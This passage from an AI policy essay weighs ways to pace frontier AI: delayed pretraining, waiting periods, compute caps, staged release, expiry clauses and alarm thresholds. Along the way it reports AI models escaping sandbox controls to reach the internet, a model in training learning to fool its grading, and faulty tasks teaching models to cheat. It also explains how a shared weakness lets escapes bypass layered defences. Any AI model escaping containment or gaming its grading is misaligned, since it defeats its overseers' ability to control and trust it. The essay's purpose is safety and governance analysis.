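Such changes are sometimes justified. The EU's compute threshold shows how outdated a fixed number can become, and a company may learn that one of its original conditions was pointless. But these changes are dangerous because the company that a trigger burdens also decides whether to keep it. A possible safeguard is to let a company tighten a trigger immediately but make it wait, say, six months before loosening one, and to let someone else judge whether the condition has been met.

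### Taking effect sooner

The US government was able to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 because it already had the legal power. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI development at some point, and argues that unless people work out the mechanisms now, policymakers will later use flawed ones. A prepared plan would specify which activities have to stop, who checks that they have, and how they can start again.

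Legislators can also settle a principle and let an agency adjust the details. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI frameworks from the United States, China and the EU and found that all of them include some way to make changes. The European Commission, for example, can amend certain key parts of the AI Act without a new law. But none of the four specifies what information would lead to a change, such as what evidence would make the EU add a use of AI to its high-risk list. The power to change a rule quickly saves little time if officials must first argue about when to use it, so it works best when the framework also specifies what would trigger a change.

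Liu proposes setting up adjustment funds in advance that start paying automatically when measured effects on workers pass a set level, so that help doesn't have to wait for a new budget.

However, powers prepared in advance can be abused. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a dangerous model, but only through a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so weak.

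Review clauses and expiry dates make early action safer because mistakes become easier to undo. A review clause requires someone to reconsider a rule, and an expiry date ends the rule unless legislators renew it. In the worked decision, if the early rule has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, an expiry date lowers the share of irreversible harm that justifies acting at once from 83 percent to 61 percent, because a wrong rule then lapses without doing harm.

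Expiry dates can fail because lawmakers make temporary rules permanent or let them lapse for reasons unrelated to their merits. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 during a dispute over the federal budget, although few people thought it was a bad law.

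### Slowing the change

If growth slows, a delay of the same length does less harm. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) made this argument, calling for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced two measures at the company. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, which it calls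 an experiment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training in September, after a model got around its security controls and reached the internet.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

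The estimate is so low mainly because research continues. While the training run waits, Anthropic's staff can still test new methods with the models they already have. They lose only the extra help that the next model would have given them. Suppose that model would make research 6 percent faster. In 42 days without it, the staff do as much as they could have done in about 39.6 days with it, so they lose about 2.4 days. (The 6 percent is invented, and the project's model is more complicated.) The delayed run can also use whatever the staff discover during the wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) warns of this "algorithmic overhang", in which unused improvements pile up and are then applied all at once.

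The result depends heavily on how useful the next model would be. If it made research 50 percent faster, the same calculation gives a loss of 14 days. If research stopped for six weeks, the loss would be close to the full 42 days.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model, as long as the company maintains it, because it applies to every new AI model and each delay also pushes back later ones. The table combines Lifland's figures with those from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

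| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, but a company might decide that a modest update doesn't advance the frontier.

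Limiting the research itself would slow progress more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year, roughly as long as California took to pass its AI law and bring it into force. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests that, politics aside, the best policy may be to combine a limit with a wait, because the limit works at once and the wait helps more in the long run.

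Success can be measured by safety work as well as by forecast dates. Anthropic wanted the six weeks for such work, and an earlier pause shows what that time can achieve. By spring 2026 the company was creating practice tasks for its models faster than it could check them, and faulty tasks can teach a model to cheat. In April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month, which let staff work through the backlog. They flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks and put them back only after repairing them. Some faulty tasks still got through, and Anthropic suspects that they contributed to its later incidents.

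Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, suggests that extra safety work can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if it doesn't slow capabilities. In Gan's model, a company takes the computing power for this work from serving customers instead of from capabilities research. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. As in Gan's other model, the results depend on how productive safety research is.

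Outsiders can't easily tell whether a pause is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. This would help answer such questions.

People who want a slowdown disagree about how much is enough. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the measures to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slower progress, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a full stop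 because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, responds to this kind of worry by arguing that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a few months' lead in research. If so, the United States could give up some of that lead without losing much, as long as it kept its advantage in computing.

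### Limiting the damage

A developer that releases a model to a few people first can find some faults before they reach everyone. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each month. If the developer releases the model to 10 million people at once and takes two months to notice the fault, it will harm about 2,000 people. In a one-month trial with 20,000 users, it would harm about two people on average, with an 86 percent chance of at least one case. A trial with 1,000 users would have only a 10 percent chance of producing a case, which may be too low for the trial to be useful. In a trial of any size, the developer must also recognise a case when it occurs.

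Staged release doesn't help if a model does harm before anyone outside the company can use it, as in the Hugging Face break-in. annawang therefore proposes stages inside the company. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of a new version with an auditor. For a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and 90 later, staff could use that version only for safety testing. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, such as needing the new version to counter a model that was already doing damage.

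A fault that gets through is less dangerous if people can easily go back to an earlier version. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was learning to fool its grading. Because the company had saved earlier versions, it could return to one from before the problem and lose only three days of training. This is Collingridge's remedy on a small scale. Going back is harder for customers who have built their work around a model, so a developer that wants to be able to withdraw a model quickly needs to keep an older version available, and customers need to know they can switch to it.

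Several independent safeguards can also make up for slow noticing. Anthropic admits that in its July incidents it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If each of three layers stops 90 percent of escape attempts and they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But the layers often share a weakness. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a software service the company had provided so that they wouldn't need direct access. If one fault like that disables all three layers, they protect no better than a single layer.

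The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend works in a similar way outside the companies. A hospital with offline backups can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, even if nobody yet knows whether an AI system was responsible. This makes the perception delay less harmful without shortening it. However, resilience takes years to build, and an organisation that has never been attacked may find the expense hard to justify.

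### False alarms and over-correction

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose that missing a real attack would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a response would prevent it. Pausing a test for half an hour does 1 unit of harm, so it is worth doing if at least one alert in 1,000 is real. A three-month halt to a company's research does 300 units, so it is worth doing only if the chance that the alert is real is above 30 percent. Weak signals should therefore trigger small, temporary responses, and more disruptive responses should require stronger evidence.

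Even an easy response can fail if there are too many alarms. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and a team that has to pause its work ten times a day will look for ways around the rule. Wide reporting duties and sensitive early-warning indicators carry the same risk. Governments need enough staff to read what comes in, and someone has to remove the indicators that prove useless.

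Making each response stronger is more likely to cause over-correction than making it earlier, as the car dealer found. A trigger that sets off a severe and permanent ban is the riskiest. A trigger can also go off again before the first response has had any effect, so it should take account of measures already on their way. A temporary limit with an expiry date is easier to correct. Better monitoring carries little risk of over-correction on its own, because it gives people more information without committing them to a response.

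Good records, incident reports, independent layers of defence and the ability to withdraw a system are useful whether AI's risks turn out to be ordinary or catastrophic. They reduce fraud and faulty products, and they give people a better chance of responding in time to a catastrophic risk. They also cost money, which is a particular burden for small companies.

The case for slowing AI down depends on how large and how close the danger is. If the danger is small, every month of delay holds back useful technology for little gain. Amodei is well aware of that harm, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the danger is as large and as close as Lifland believes, neither reporting and resilience nor a delay of a few weeks will be enough. Governments can still prepare and test ways to slow AI development before they agree on whether to use them.
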